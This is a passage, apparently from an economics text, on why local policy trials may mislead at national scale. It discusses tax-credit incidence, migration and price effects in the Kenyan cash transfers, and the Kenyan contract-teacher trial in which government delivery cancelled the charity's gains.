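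Wager and Xu use their estimates to optimize the payment. The company works out whether a slightly higher or lower payment would be better, moves a little in that direction, and measures again. Each step relies on new data on how people respond near the current payment, so the search cannot jump to a distant payment that looks good only because the model is wrong there. But it can stop at a payment that is better than those nearby but worse than one further away.

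An agency could vary an earnings supplement in the same way, by a few dollars for each claimant. This would measure how much more people work when they keep more of their pay, but not how employers respond. In the earlier formula for a tax credit, employers capture ε/(ε + η) of the money, where ε is workers' response and η is employers' response. If the agency finds that ε is 0.5, employers could still capture anything from a third of the credit (if η is 1) to two-thirds (if η is 0.25). To tell these cases apart, the agency would also have to vary what employers pay, for example through small random wage subsidies.

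### Taxes, migration and national prices

As in the basic income trials, outside money paid for both the American allowances and the Kenyan transfers. If Kenya instead taxed one region to pay another, spending would fall in the taxed region. If the multiplier were the same in both regions, national output would not rise. It would rise only if recipients spent more of each extra dollar than taxpayers, or if businesses near the recipients had more idle capacity.

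The transfers in Kenya came to less than 0.1% of national output, too little to affect interest rates, the exchange rate or the price of imported goods. Egger and colleagues point out that this makes their results easier to interpret. It also means the study cannot show how those rates and prices would change if every poor household in the country received $1,000.

Migration makes it harder to predict a national programme's effects from a local trial. People may move into the trial area to claim a benefit they could not get at home, which makes the programme look more expensive and the housing market tighter. A national programme would remove that reason for moving, but it might give people in poor areas enough money to move to cities, as Mexico's school grants may have done.

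### The same teachers' contract from a charity and a government

A trial can cover an entire market and still mislead if the organization that delivers the policy is better at it than the government will be. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) measured this difference directly in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*. Kenya's government planned to hire extra primary teachers on fixed-term contracts, outside the civil service and for less pay. Earlier trials in several countries had found that such teachers improved learning at low cost. Contract teachers have a reason to work hard if the school renews their contracts only when they do well.

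Bold and colleagues randomly assigned 192 state schools from all eight provinces to three groups of 64. Schools in the first group hired a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, those in the second hired one through the government, and those in the third received no contract teacher. Both contracts had the same written terms. Pupils' test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the schools that hired through World Vision and by roughly zero in those that hired through the government.

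The delivery gap, Y(1′) − Y(1) in the earlier notation, is therefore about −0.18, which cancels the whole benefit. World Vision did not usually run programmes in schools, so its success can't have come from long experience in education.

The researchers looked for the reasons in their data and found that differences in the teachers' observable characteristics, such as qualifications, explained little. The government's schools received fewer monitoring visits, and their teachers waited longer for pay. Of the two, only late pay was significantly associated with smaller gains in test scores.

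The other explanation is political. The government was preparing to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for all of them. Teachers the government hired for the trial may have concluded that they would keep their jobs however they performed. Bold and colleagues find some support for this in surveys of teachers and in differences between schools, and they see the effect only in the government group. They describe their evidence on the causes as tentative.

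This reaction is a scale effect that an isolated pilot would probably have missed, because a union has little reason to fight over 64 teachers. The trial could capture it because the national expansion began during the trial. A simulator with accurate models of pupils, teachers and budgets would also have missed it unless someone had included the union.

The trial also varied teachers' pay, whether the school or a central office hired them, and whether parents on the school committee received training in overseeing them. The largest gain, 0.4 standard deviations, came from high pay combined with training. Only 16 schools had that combination, and it was the best of four, so the figure is probably too high because of the optimizer's curse.

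Letting schools choose their own teachers worked better when the charity ran the scheme, but having officials choose centrally worked better when the government ran it. These comparisons also rest on few schools. If they are right, an optimizer that used only the charity's results would wrongly recommend local hiring to the government.

The charity World Vision could not realistically have replaced the government. It worked in only a small fraction of Kenya's districts, and foreign aid for primary education through all such organizations was about $4 million a year, compared with a ministry budget of $731 million.

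The trial began in June 2010, but by October political pressure had led the ministry to hire the 18,000 teachers without waiting for the results. It gave them non-renewable two-year contracts, which removed the incentive that was supposed to make contract teachers work harder.
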